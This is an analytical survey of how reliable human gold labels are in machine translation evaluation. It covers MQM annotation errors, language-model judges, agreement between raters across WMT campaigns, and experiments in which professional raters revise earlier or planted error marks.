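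The judge's design may explain some of its leniency. After a first pass, two copies of the model debate the errors in each category. One copy starts from a version with every major error downgraded to minor, and both are instructed to lean towards "minor" when the severity is hard to decide. A wrong label this extreme can badly lower a judge's correlation, but the judge would still be wrong if the label were corrected.

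### Where the marks may have come from

This annotation has eighteen marks, but the guidelines allow only five, so one rater who followed them could not have produced it.

One explanation is that software merged several raters' marks. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) report in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* that a team of eight professional translators rated the Chinese–English segments, with one rater per segment. But the documentation for Google's toolkit for these data mentions a small subset of segments that all eight rated, and *MQM Re-Annotation* uses three human annotations for every news segment it takes from the same campaign. The toolkit only supplies each rater's ratings separately, so anyone who wants a single list of marks per segment has to combine them. If someone pooled eight raters' marks and added up the points, a total of 56 would be an average of 7 per rater,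 which is ordinary. Merging would also explain why "Commissioner" appears under two categories.

The pronouns fit this explanation less well. The list has exactly as many marks on "you", "her" and "she" as the sentence has pronouns, and one "don" for each "don't". Raters working separately would probably have marked some of the same words, which would give repeats unless the software removed them. And because each rater has only five marks, at least two professional translators would have had to call correct pronouns major mistranslations. A simpler explanation is that a single rater ignored the limit, or that a program turned a mark on a longer passage into marks on separate words.

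The fragment "don" suggests a processing fault, since no rater would consider it a word. According to Google's documentation, the released ratings and the toolkit's copies of the translations sometimes differ in punctuation or spacing. The toolkit's developers wrote scripts to realign the marks with the text, and these changed or lost some marks. This is likely to happen at an apostrophe, although the documentation also says that recent years have fewer such problems. Software that splits words at apostrophes would also produce "don".

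The released data record which rater made each mark, so they can settle much of this. If several people made the eighteen marks, the merging explanation is right and the code needs correcting. If one person made them all, the next step is to check that rater's other segments. Feng and colleagues may also have introduced the fault when they assembled the example, in which case WMT's own scores could be unaffected.

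Feng and colleagues report similar errors in the annotations of several systems' translations. If every system lost the same number of points on this sentence, comparisons between systems would not change. But when every pronoun is penalized, the total penalty depends on the wording. A system that wrote "there is no direct line" would have avoided a "you" and a "don't", and so lost 6 fewer points because of a choice unrelated to quality.

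### A wrong label that favoured the judge

In the Chinese watch review described earlier, by contrast, the judge's score of −4 matched the gold score, although the rater had marked four minor style errors and overlooked two missing remarks. Feng and colleagues present the case as a success and credit the debate with correcting overestimated errors.

In its first pass, the judge marked both missing remarks as major omissions, which is probably how the guidelines would treat them. The debate then reduced them to minor, which made the annotation worse but raised the judge's measured accuracy, because it helped bring the judge's total into line with the faulty gold score.

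Feng and colleagues ran two other judges on the same translation, EAPrompt and GEMBA-MQM, which also prompt a language model to list errors. EAPrompt scored it −13 and GEMBA-MQM scored it −10, and Feng and colleagues count the major errors these judges reported as mistakes by the judges. A corrected gold score would include one or two major omissions. It would also include two to four minor style errors, because three of the four style errors in the gold annotation are parts of one clumsy phrase, "on the 12 number". The corrected score would therefore be between −7 and −14, a range that includes the scores from EAPrompt and GEMBA-MQM but not the debating judge's score.

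The two rival judges don't deserve much credit for this, since neither listed the omission, and the major errors they marked were in phrases that are clumsy at worst. Correcting the label would improve their results on a measure that compares scores. The debating judge would do better on a measure that compares the errors found, because it was the only one of the three that flagged the missing remarks.

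### Errors that raters left unmarked

Language models often flag errors that the human raters did not mark. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on Chinese–English translations from WMT's 2022 and 2023 campaigns, and all three were stricter than the raters. GPT-4o flagged 3.29 errors per segment, while the raters marked 1.59. Even if it had found every error the raters marked, more than half of its flags would have counted as false alarms.

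Wang and colleagues read random samples of the disagreements. They concluded that the models had generally not invented errors and were, in many if not most cases, more sensitive to subtle errors than the raters. They describe three flags, which deserve different verdicts.

- **"The battery is working."** GPT-4o marked "working" as a major accuracy error. The Chinese, 电池在用, means that the battery is in use. The flag is right, because a battery that someone is using need not be working well, and a reader could take the sentence as a report on its condition. Whether the error is major depends on the surrounding text, which the paper does not print. The raters' blank therefore cost 1 or 5 points.
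- **"Anti-fraud tips."** GPT-4 Turbo marked a minor accuracy error in this heading. Wang and colleagues agree, on the grounds that "Fraud prevention tips" might be better. But the two phrases mean the same thing and both are normal English. A preference like this carries no penalty, so the raters were right not to deduct anything.
- **A future tense.** GPT-4 Turbo called it incorrect. Chinese verbs do not mark tense, and Wang and colleagues say that the time was unclear in the source sentence. Unless the rest of the document rules out the future, the translation is acceptable and the flag is wrong.

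Only the battery flag exposes a clear label error. The paper's example of an MQM mark suggests a strict standard. The source sentence means that she is the person in charge of the project, and the translation "She is responsible for this project" is marked as a major accuracy error. Many reviewers would accept that translation or call the difference minor.

Wang and colleagues then made GPT-4o less strict. They asked it to grade each error from 1 to 5, discarded grades 1 and 2, and counted grade 3 as minor and grades 4 and 5 as major. Discarding the low grades instead of counting them as minor errors cut the number of flags from 2,428 to 1,307 and raised the Pearson correlation with the human scores slightly, from 0.492 to 0.504. The two versions cover slightly different sets of segments, so the comparison is not exact.

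That improvement has two possible causes. The discarded flags may have been unnecessary, like the one on "Anti-fraud tips", or they may have marked real errors that the raters overlooked, like the battery. Discarding either kind brings the model closer to the gold labels, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the judge has improved or has learned to overlook the same errors as the raters. Someone would have to read a sample of the discarded flags and decide which were right.

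### How far such cases can be generalised

In both papers, the authors themselves judged whether the gold annotations were wrong, and both groups had a reason to side with the model. Feng and colleagues were promoting their judge, and Wang and colleagues went on to train a metric on GPT-4o's annotations. Neither paper gives an error rate. Feng and colleagues report "several instances" of wrong gold labels, and Wang and colleagues do not count how many of the flags they read were correct.

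Feng and colleagues also found their examples by looking where the judge and the gold label differed most. This is a good way to find bad labels, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In the 2023 campaign, WMT's raters annotated 16 translations of each of 1,177 Chinese segments, including the human reference, for a total of nearly 19,000. Even if only one label in a thousand were badly wrong, there would be about 19 bad labels, enough to fill the top of a list sorted by disagreement.

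Some surprising labels also turn out to be right. The same raters placed the human reference below most of the translation systems, which usually suggests a problem with the ratings. The organisers, Freitag and colleagues, rechecked the annotations and confirmed that the reference contained many errors.

Searching for large disagreements also misses every wrong label that the judge's score happens to match. The watch review would be at the bottom of a list sorted from largest disagreement to smallest.

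## What happens when several experts rate the same texts

A second expert who rates the same texts independently may catch a mistake that the judge and the first expert both made. The differences between experts also roughly indicate how far to trust any single set of labels.

### Professionals and crowd workers

In 2020, WMT used crowd workers to rate Chinese–English translations by comparing each with a human translation, and a mix of researchers and translators to rate English–German. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate the leading systems using MQM. Each language pair had six raters, three of whom rated each segment. The raters also scored human translations, which were mixed in with the machine output and not labeled.

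The rankings changed a great deal. For Chinese–English, WMT's raters had ranked a professional human translation last of nine, but the professional MQM raters ranked it second of ten, behind the only other human translation. It lost 3.62 points per segment, while the best machine system lost 5.03. One English–German entry was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, but the MQM raters ranked it third, ahead of every machine system. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. That can't fully explain the English–German result, since crowd workers didn't produce those ratings.

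These comparisons change the rating procedure as well as the raters. Two other groups, one of crowd workers and one of professionals, used the same 0 to 6 scale, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the difference between raters. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers ranked a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh, with all ten averages between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. Their averages were also less noisy, because each segment had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had already found that professional translators agree with each other more than non-experts do, and see a wider gap between human and machine translation.

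The choice of raters also changed the metrics' measured accuracy, even though the metrics' scores stayed the same. With MQM as the gold standard, the average system-level rank correlation between metrics and humans was 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. With WMT's own ratings as the gold standard, it was 0.44 and 0.31. Almost every metric that Freitag and colleagues examined also matched the MQM ranking better than WMT's human raters did. These figures are based on few systems, only seven for English–German, so the result for any single metric is uncertain.

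The professionals also differed among themselves. For Chinese–English, the strictest MQM rater deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, even though all the raters had about the same workload, with equal numbers of segments from every system. The professionals who used the 0–6 scale ranked the systems in almost the same order as the MQM raters did, but the two groups' scores for individual segments had a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

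### Ranking people alongside metrics

A metric that agrees moderately with one group of professionals may therefore agree with them as well as another group would. Proietti and colleagues tested this by entering human raters into WMT's rankings as if they were metrics.

For the 2020 data, the researchers divided the six MQM raters into three separate groups, choosing the division that kept the most segments (681 for English–German and 895 for Chinese–English). They used one group's ratings as the gold labels and scored the other two groups and all the metrics against those labels in the same way. They repeated this for later WMT campaigns, where some of the human baselines used ESA or simple numerical scales instead of MQM.

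The table gives the results for 2020 and 2023. "Systems" is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well an evaluator ranks whole systems. "Translations" is accuracy on pairs of translations of the same source. Ranks are in brackets, and evaluators share a rank when the difference between them is not statistically significant.

| Test set | Measure | Second MQM group | Third MQM group | Best metric |
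|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | Systems | 96.5 (1) | 90.4 (2) | 86.8 (2) |
| | Translations | 58.9 (1) | 56.8 (2) | 51.7 (3) |
| 2020 Chinese–English | Systems | 88.1 (1) | 92.1 (1) | 72.6 (2) |
| | Translations | 55.7 (1) | 52.8 (2) | 50.7 (3) |
| 2023 English–German | Systems | 93.2 (1) | 93.5 (1) | 94.5 (1) |
| | Translations | 57.7 (6) | 58.4 (5) | 62.5 (1) |
| 2023 Chinese–English | Systems | 95.2 (1) | 95.5 (1) | 93.2 (1) |
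| | Translations | 52.9 (2) | 51.7 (5) | 54.6 (1) |

In 2020, the MQM groups did better than nearly every metric. By 2023, the best metrics matched them at judging systems and beat them at judging individual translations. Better metrics probably account for much of the change, because the 2020 comparison contains mostly metrics from around that year, as Proietti and colleagues left out any metric trained on the test set.

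The 2023 English–German data include a fourth MQM group, assembled by Kocmi and colleagues, which did much worse. Its raters marked far fewer errors than WMT's. The group ranked 14th on translations with an accuracy of 46.7, below the 50.1 of BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Raters who mark so few errors give many translations the same perfect score, and each tie counts as wrong if the gold raters preferred one of the two translations.

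Proietti and colleagues also varied which humans supplied the gold labels. For English–German in 2023, they dropped the evaluators who had rated only a few segments, which raised the number of usable segments from 145 to 376. They then used each of the three remaining MQM groups as gold in turn. On translations, a metric came first every time and the other two human groups ranked between third and eighth, so the general result did not depend on the choice of group.

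The order of the metrics depended on which group of raters was used as gold. BLEURT-20 was in the second rank on systems with the first group as gold, at 93.4, but had the highest score, 97.1, with the second. A developer choosing a metric from one of these tables could have chosen differently if WMT had assigned the same work to different professionals.

Despite these results, Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics have reached human parity. One of their reasons is that the measure for translations may be unfair to people, because it appears to favour evaluators that give continuous scores, and human ratings move in steps. In one of their tables, where the gold labels come from raters who used a scale from 0 to 100, a control that generates random scores gets 47.9. That is higher than two of the three groups of professional MQM raters, which get 47.0 and 42.2.

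Another reason is that some of the human ratings may be poor. On the 2023 English–German set, most of the human baselines tie with BLEU for second rank at the system level, but the set has only 145 segments, so these estimates are uncertain.

The tests may also be too easy. For English–Spanish in 2024, a control metric that uses only the translation shared a rank with the human ESA baseline when scoring systems and beat it when scoring individual translations, by 66.4 to 63.8. Without access to the source, the metric can't check whether a translation has the right meaning. Since it still did at least as well as the human baseline, the translations probably differ mainly in small matters of fluency, so the test provides little evidence about which evaluators would catch a serious mistranslation.

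Random errors in ratings lower measured agreement, an effect called attenuation. This is another reason for caution, because the effect is larger between two noisy raters than between a consistent metric and one of them.

### Agreement in 70 language pairs

WMT has repeated its MQM ratings for only a few language pairs. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) of Apple collected two independent rounds of MQM ratings from professional annotators for 70 language pairs. The texts were mostly web passages of around 140 words. The researchers also analysed WMT's 2023 MQM ratings and its 2025 ESA ratings.

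They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same text, and expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings in the data, whichever texts they belong to. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the raters disagree more than chance would predict.

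Suppose the judge in the invented dataset is a second human rater. Its scores for the six translations differ from the expert's by 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 5 points, so the observed disagreement (the mean squared difference) is 28/6, or 4.67. The average squared difference over all pairs of the twelve scores is 21.39. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4.67/21.39 = 0.78.

Many researchers treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Human agreement was below this for nearly all of the 70 language pairs. The exceptions included translation into English from Russian, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Agreement was lowest for pairs that do not involve English. Agreement was also below 0.667 on WMT's 2023 data and for nearly all the languages and domains in the 2025 data.

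These low figures may partly reflect differences in strictness, because alpha falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if they agree on which translations are better. If a second rater gave each of the six invented translations 3 points less than the expert did, the two would rank them identically and their scores would correlate perfectly, but alpha would be only 0.53. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for this kind of work.

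They then had four language models do the same annotation: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None was a leading model when the study appeared in October 2026, and the researchers switched off or limited reasoning in the three models they hosted themselves. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current judges perform. To compare a model with people, the researchers replaced each human round in turn with the model's ratings, recalculated alpha each time and averaged the alpha values.

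Gemini agreed with the humans significantly better than the humans agreed with each other on 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse on 7. Twenty of the 25 were pairs without English, where human agreement was lowest. On WMT's 2025 ESA scores, by contrast, Gemini did better than the humans in 8 of the 44 combinations of language pair and domain, and worse in 20.

The replacement procedure resembles the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025 to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the omitted annotator is closer to the others. Its results vary a lot by task, and it becomes unreliable when the human annotators agree poorly. This limitation applies to most of Gemini's 25 wins. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such wins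 as evidence that a model can replace people.

### When a model sides with one rater, or with neither

For translation from English into Hindi and into Thai, agreement between the two rounds of human ratings, measured by alpha, was negative or close to zero. Gemini agreed with one round far more than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues infer that one round in each language had problems, and suggest using models to flag such rounds for investigation.

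That is a sensible use, but Gemini's agreement with one round doesn't show which round was bad. The round it matched may have been the careful one, or Gemini and those raters may both have marked only the obvious errors while the other raters read more closely. Only three people annotated the Thai data, so one careless or unusually strict person could have affected a large part of a round.

In WMT's 2025 campaign, the human ratings of English to Egyptian Arabic translations agreed with each other but not with the models' ratings. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language of the Arab world, instead of the Egyptian variety. The guidelines required a score of 0 for translations in the wrong variety, and the human raters followed them. Alpha between the two human rounds was above 0.90 in every domain. The models'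 prompt contained the same instruction, but they gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, and their alpha with the humans was negative.

The humans were right here, because the guidelines are clear about how to score the wrong variety. Lavie and colleagues found a similar gap when they used the same campaign's data to test whether evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, which the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, the second human rater achieved an F1 of 98%. The best automatic evaluators reached 84%, and many were within a few points of a control metric that isn't given the translation, which reached 76%. When most of the translations are catastrophic, an evaluator can get a fairly high F1 just by flagging all of them.

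Almaghout and colleagues propose using models to find bad human ratings in Hindi and Thai. Using the models that way on this dataset would have flagged correct ratings. The flags would still have been useful if someone who knew Arabic had then read the flagged translations, but automatically replacing the human scores with the models' scores would have made the gold labels much worse.

### Agreement on the errors themselves

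Raters can give a passage the same score and still mark different errors in it. Almaghout and colleagues therefore also compared the marks in WMT's 2023 data, counting two marks as a match if they shared at least one character. In the rows on severity and category, matches also had to have the same severity or category, respectively.

| Type of mark | F1 between human rounds | F1 between Gemini and humans |
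|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Inappropriate terminology | 0.07 | 0.05 |

If two raters each mark 100 mistranslations, an F1 of 0.37 means that 37 of each rater's marks match one of the other's. The remaining 63 may be false marks, or real errors that the other rater missed or put in another category.

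Confusion between categories probably explains part of the very low figure for terminology. A wrong technical term is often a mistranslation too, and two raters who both notice it may choose different labels. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* removed terminology as a separate category partly for this reason. It argues that it is unclear what counts as a term and hard to get raters to draw the distinction consistently.

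Raters in the 2023 data also rarely agreed on which passages had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10. The passages were long, averaging 144 words for English–German, and a single disputed comma is enough to make a passage count as having an error. The F1 was 0.47 on WMT's 2025 ESA data. This matters for tests that ask a judge whether a translation is error-free, because one rater's "yes" may poorly predict another's.

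Lavie and colleagues scored a second set of human marks from WMT's 2025 campaign as if it came from an automatic system. They report an average character F1 of 47.5% for the second human and 13.5% for the best automatic system, a fine-tuned Google model called GemSpanEval. The 47.5% average appears to be wrong, because the printed figures for the 14 language pairs average 40.0%.

Even that figure is misleading, because the results range from 12% for English–Japanese and English–Chinese to 93% for English–Maasai. The four highest come from Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri. Many translations in these languages were in the wrong language, dialect or script, or contained invented text, and raters often marked an entire segment as wrong. When two raters both do this, their marks overlap almost completely. On the other ten language pairs, people still did better than GemSpanEval, averaging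 27% to its 10%, but they usually marked different characters from one another.

The Maasai ratings also show how much the result depends on the measure of agreement. The raters' marks overlapped almost perfectly, yet Almaghout and colleagues report remarkably low alpha for the scores on the same translations, probably because most of the translations were very bad. If nearly all the scores are close to zero, the disagreement expected by chance is tiny, so even small differences between raters can lower alpha sharply.

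### More time and better-qualified raters

Low agreement between raters may mean that the task is difficult, or that the raters were not careful or skilled enough. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* tried to use more careful and skilled raters. It used 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 campaign, each with eight Russian translations, seven from leading systems and one by a human. Thirteen professional translators with language degrees, who had passed editing tests and interviews, rated the translations without time pressure.

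One group of raters used a new procedure called RATE, in which they graded each error from 1 to 5 and scored accuracy and fluency separately. A second group rated the same translations with ESA. The raters in this second group worked in-house and had native Russian and advanced English, but they did not need a translation degree or experience as translators.

| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors marked | Major errors marked |
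|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house raters, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The professional translators marked seven times as many errors as WMT's raters, and eight times as many major errors. Fussiness is an unlikely explanation, because only 0.33 of their 4.66 errors per translation had the lowest grade, which covers negligible or debatable problems.

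The in-house raters used nearly the same procedure as the WMT raters and still marked five times as many errors, so ESA itself is not the main cause of the low WMT count. They also marked almost as many major errors as the professional translators, which suggests that time and care mattered more than a degree for spotting serious problems. The study can't properly separate these influences, because the in-house raters had more detailed guidelines than the WMT raters, with examples of errors specific to Russian, and also spent more than four times as long on each translation. The paper acknowledges that having the same people apply every procedure would have been a better test, but would have cost too much.

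Even with the extra effort, the raters did not agree on everything. The in-house raters found 52% of the errors that the professional translators marked, and the translators found 65% of the errors that the in-house raters marked. When three in-house raters annotated every segment, the average overlap between pairs of raters was 59%.

The study also compared the marks of two automatic judges with those of the human groups. GEMBA-MQM, a prompted version of GPT-4o, found 44% of the translators' errors, the trained metric XCOMET-XXL found 33%, and WMT's human raters found 21%. This comparison ignores false marks, so a judge can raise its percentage by marking more text.

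In its overlap figures, the study counts a group as having found 100% of the other group's errors in any segment where the other group marked none. WMT's raters marked few errors, so this probably inflates the finding that the translators found 90% of them. It has little effect on the finding that WMT's raters found 21% of the translators' errors, because the translators left few segments unmarked.

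The professional translators' ratings also distinguished the systems better. On this sample, their scores divided the eight entries into seven groups that differed significantly, while WMT's ESA scores divided them into two, one of which contained seven entries. A judge that ranked those seven entries correctly could have gained little credit under WMT's labels. This evidence covers only one language pair, and the gap may be smaller where WMT's raters were more thorough.

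### Is disagreement error or variation?

One way to treat a disagreement between qualified raters is to assume that somebody made a mistake and try to remove it. Most of the researchers above tend to take this approach. Proietti and colleagues suggest collecting several annotations per translation to reach a consensus, and designing procedures that produce higher agreement. Almaghout and colleagues recommend clearer guidelines, better training and measures against fatigue.

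The other way is to keep the disagreement as information. Suppose four out of ten professionals mark "will notice no difference" as flat. Some ordinary readers would probably find it flat too. A gold label that records only the majority view, "no error", discards this information. A judge that gave the phrase a 40% chance of being an error would match the raters' split exactly, but it would lose credit against that label for not giving 0%.

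Several findings suggest that much of the disagreement is error. For English–Russian, extra time and training seem to have increased the number of major errors raters found by more than differences in taste would explain. Taste also would not explain why alphas were near zero for Hindi and Thai when professionals working under the same guidelines agreed much more in other languages.

WMT's 2023 data also fit the second view. Raters agreed more about major errors and mistranslations than about minor errors and awkward style, where personal standards matter more. For severity, the pattern was reversed on the 70-language test set, where F1 between the human rounds was 0.20 for major errors and 0.27 for minor ones. Raters can clearly disagree about serious errors too, though major errors may have been rarer in that set, which would make matches harder to get.

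Which treatment is right depends on what the raters disagree about. Suppose four of the ten professionals overlook "bench" in "The bench has lowered its interest rates on Tuesday". It would be wrong to record a 40% chance that the translation is correct, because the source shows that "bench" is a mistranslation. The four labels are errors, and they would still be errors if six or seven raters had made the same mistake. For "will notice no difference", neither the source nor the guidelines determine whether the phrase is too flat to pass, so forcing the raters to agree would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate.

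Some disagreements lie between these cases. Raters may agree that a translation changes the meaning slightly but disagree on whether this would mislead a reader. A more precise definition of a "major" error could settle many of these disagreements, but it would have to set a threshold, and a judge that used a different, equally reasonable threshold would then have lower measured accuracy.

### Why agreement cannot show who is right

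Two raters may agree because they are both right, or because they made the same mistake. Suppose a passage contains five errors. Two hurried raters each notice only the most obvious one, while a careful rater finds all five. The hurried raters have an F1 of 1 with each other, but the careful rater has an F1 of 2 × 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.33 with either of them. If one hurried rater supplies the gold labels, the careful rater will look much worse than the other hurried rater, and so will an automatic judge that finds all five errors.

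Using the other hurried rater as gold would produce the same result. By changing the gold group, Proietti and colleagues could therefore rule out that their result depended on one group's peculiarities, but they couldn't detect mistakes that the groups shared. Adding more hurried raters doesn't help either. Five of them would form a majority for marking one error, and a vote would remove the careful rater's four correct marks.

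Low agreement between two raters doesn't show which of them made the mistakes. Even if one is careful and the other careless, both get the same F1 when their labels are compared, because the score doesn't depend on which rater is treated as the reference.

A third opinion helps only if it comes from a rater who is likely to be right for independent reasons. In Egyptian Arabic, all four models gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety. Counted as extra raters, they would have outvoted the two humans four to two. Any reader of Arabic can settle that case by checking the language of the translations against the instructions. Someone needs to check the two Hindi rounds in a similar way, by reading the disputed marks alongside the English source.

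## Experiments in which raters revise earlier annotations

Several research groups have measured what happens when professional raters revise earlier annotations. In the most direct experiment, *MQM Re-Annotation*, Parker Riley and colleagues at Google gave raters a finished set of MQM marks and let them delete, change or add marks.

The translations are of news texts from WMT's 2023 campaign: 16 English versions of each of 247 Chinese segments, and 13 German versions of each of 100 English segments. Three professional translators had already marked every translation from scratch. For each document, one translator picked at random then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks made by a language model, either GEMBA-MQM or a version of Google's Gemini trained on WMT ratings from 2020 to 2022. Nobody told the raters whose marks they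 were revising.

### What the raters changed

The figures for deleted, changed, kept and added marks are percentages of the marks the raters started with, so additions can exceed 100%. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Language pair | Earlier marks made by | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added | New marks in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | The same rater | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 | 25% |
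| | A colleague | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 44% |
| | A model | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 | 71% |
| English–German | The same rater | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 | 31% |
| | A colleague | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 41% |
| | A model | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 | 73% |

For every 100 of their own marks on the Chinese–English translations, raters later deleted 10.9 and added 30.1, which left 119.2. About a quarter of the final marks (30.1 out of 119.2) were missing from the first pass. If the final list is right, the first pass had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.89, even counting every changed mark as correct. A judge that produced the final list exactly would have a measured precision of only 0.75 against the first pass.

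These shares are approximate because the published percentages are averages over raters, so a rater who made few marks counts as much as one who made many. If one rater starts with 100 marks and adds 60, and another starts with 300 and adds none, the average addition is 30%, but the total number of marks grows by only 15%.

Raters revising their own annotations added about three to four times as many marks as they deleted, and those revising a colleague's added more than twice as many as they deleted. Riley and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of revision is finding missed errors. The counts alone can't prove this, because raters who feel obliged to add something may add overly picky marks. Raters may also be too willing to leave false marks in place, which would make false marks look rarer than they are.

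### Testing for improvement without an answer key

No set of known correct marks exists, so Riley and colleagues used agreement between raters who had not seen each other's work to test whether the revised marks were better. If raters move closer to the truth when they revise, two raters working separately should also move closer to each other.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have all marked the same document. Anna then revises her own marks, and Ben revises Clara's. Ben's revised list may agree with Clara's original just because he started from it. Comparing his list with Anna's is fairer because Anna has seen neither Ben's marks nor Clara's. The two lists come from separate groups of people, so copying cannot have raised their agreement.

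The table shows how often two lists agreed on the better of two translations, or on a tie, and how much their marked characters overlapped.

| Lists compared | Chinese–English, ranking | Chinese–English, character F1 | English–German, ranking | English–German, character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's first marks and Ben's first marks | 0.526 | 0.306 | 0.572 | 0.324 |
| Anna's revision and Ben's first marks | 0.534 | 0.321 | 0.590 | 0.346 |
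| Anna's first marks and Ben's revision of Clara's | 0.549 | 0.344 | 0.613 | 0.362 |
| Anna's revision and Ben's revision of Clara's | 0.566 | 0.359 | 0.659 | 0.394 |

Agreement rose when either side revised its annotations, and rose most when both did. Swapping the roles of Ben and Clara produced the same pattern, and ranking agreement for English–German rose from 0.576 to 0.646. Revising a colleague's marks helped more than revising one's own, probably because the resulting list combines what two people noticed.

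Separate groups rule out copying, but agreement could still rise because raters mark more text. Two raters who each highlight a random tenth of the text will have a character F1 of about 0.10, which rises to about 0.125 if each highlights an eighth. Revision lengthened the lists by between a fifth and a third, so some of the extra overlap may be chance. Extra marks can also raise ranking agreement just by breaking ties. Two raters always disagree if only one of them calls a tie, but they agree half the time if both pick a winner at random.

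Using separate groups of raters also does not protect against shared mistakes. If all the raters wrongly consider "policy rate" an error, each might mark a few more instances of it on a second reading, and their lists would become more alike as they came to share the same false marks.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from seeing earlier annotations, because it has no condition in which raters start again with an unannotated copy. Everyone who revised a translation had already rated it from scratch, and doing so a second time might have uncovered many of the same errors.

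None of this makes the improvement doubtful in general. Fresh attention to a text should reveal errors that a rater overlooked, and the raters changed their own work far less than other people's, as one would expect if they were exercising judgement. But even after the rise from 0.57 to 0.66, the two sides still disagree on about a third of all comparisons, although professionals have read the translations at least twice.

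### Planted false marks

A rater who revises earlier annotations may trust them too much. People's judgements tend to drift towards values they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The rater may accept a false mark because it is already there, or skim an unmarked passage, assuming that someone has checked it.

Riley and colleagues planted false error marks to measure how readily raters accept them. In one document per language pair, they marked one or two words in every segment of every translation, choosing words that none of the three original raters had marked. They labeled each planted mark as a major error and gave it a random category. They then mixed the planted marks with the real marks of the rater who had found the most errors in the document, to make the planted ones less conspicuous.

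| Planted marks in | Deleted | Changed | Kept as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 82.3% | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| English–German | 70.8% | 4.4% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected raters to keep hardly any of the planted error marks. A few raters account for much of the problem. One English–German rater kept 78.8% of the planted marks, while the median was 13.5% for English–German and 8.8% for Chinese–English. Each planted mark that a rater keeps takes five undeserved points off the translation's score.

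The real rate of acceptance could be higher or lower than this. Raters may accept more of the false marks that people and models actually make, because those are usually more plausible than a random complaint attached to a random word. But first passes miss many errors, so a few of the random marks may have landed on real ones. The percentages are also rough because there was only one document per language pair.

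The effort of making a correction also affects how many errors raters fix. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which annotators checked automatically filled tables of emissions data. Those who had to supply the right answer whenever they rejected a value made fewer corrections than the others and left more errors uncorrected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

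### Starting from a model's marks

Using a model for the first round of marking would avoid the expense of paying two professionals to mark every text. Riley and colleagues tested this approach, treating the revised human marks as a stand-in for the truth. For English–German, one rater's first marks agreed with another group's revised marks on 57.9% of the rankings. When the same rater revised a model's marks instead, agreement was 63.0%. For Chinese–English, agreement rose from 53.0% to 55.2% in one comparison and only from 52.8% to 53.0% in another.

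These gains are harder to explain by the number of marks. On the first pass, the human raters had made 2.7 times as many marks as the models. After they revised a model's list, it had 2.5 to 2.8 times as many marks as before. So the final lists were about as long as the ones raters had made on their own, but they agreed better with other people's revisions. The model's list may have included errors that the rater would otherwise have missed, or the rater may have benefited from having read the text before.

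Revising a model's marks also took 12% less time than the first pass for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. Familiarity with the texts could explain reductions of this size.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested a version of ESA in which raters start from error marks made by GEMBA. Professional translators edited these marks on English–German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign, then chose the score without a suggestion from the model.

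| | ESA without the model | ESA with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between a rater's scores two months apart | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The model alone made 1.51 marks per segment, so the assisted raters ended up with close to the number of marks they started with. The paper's headline saving, from 71 to 31 seconds per mark, is mostly due to the model having already made most of the marks. Time per segment fell by only six seconds.

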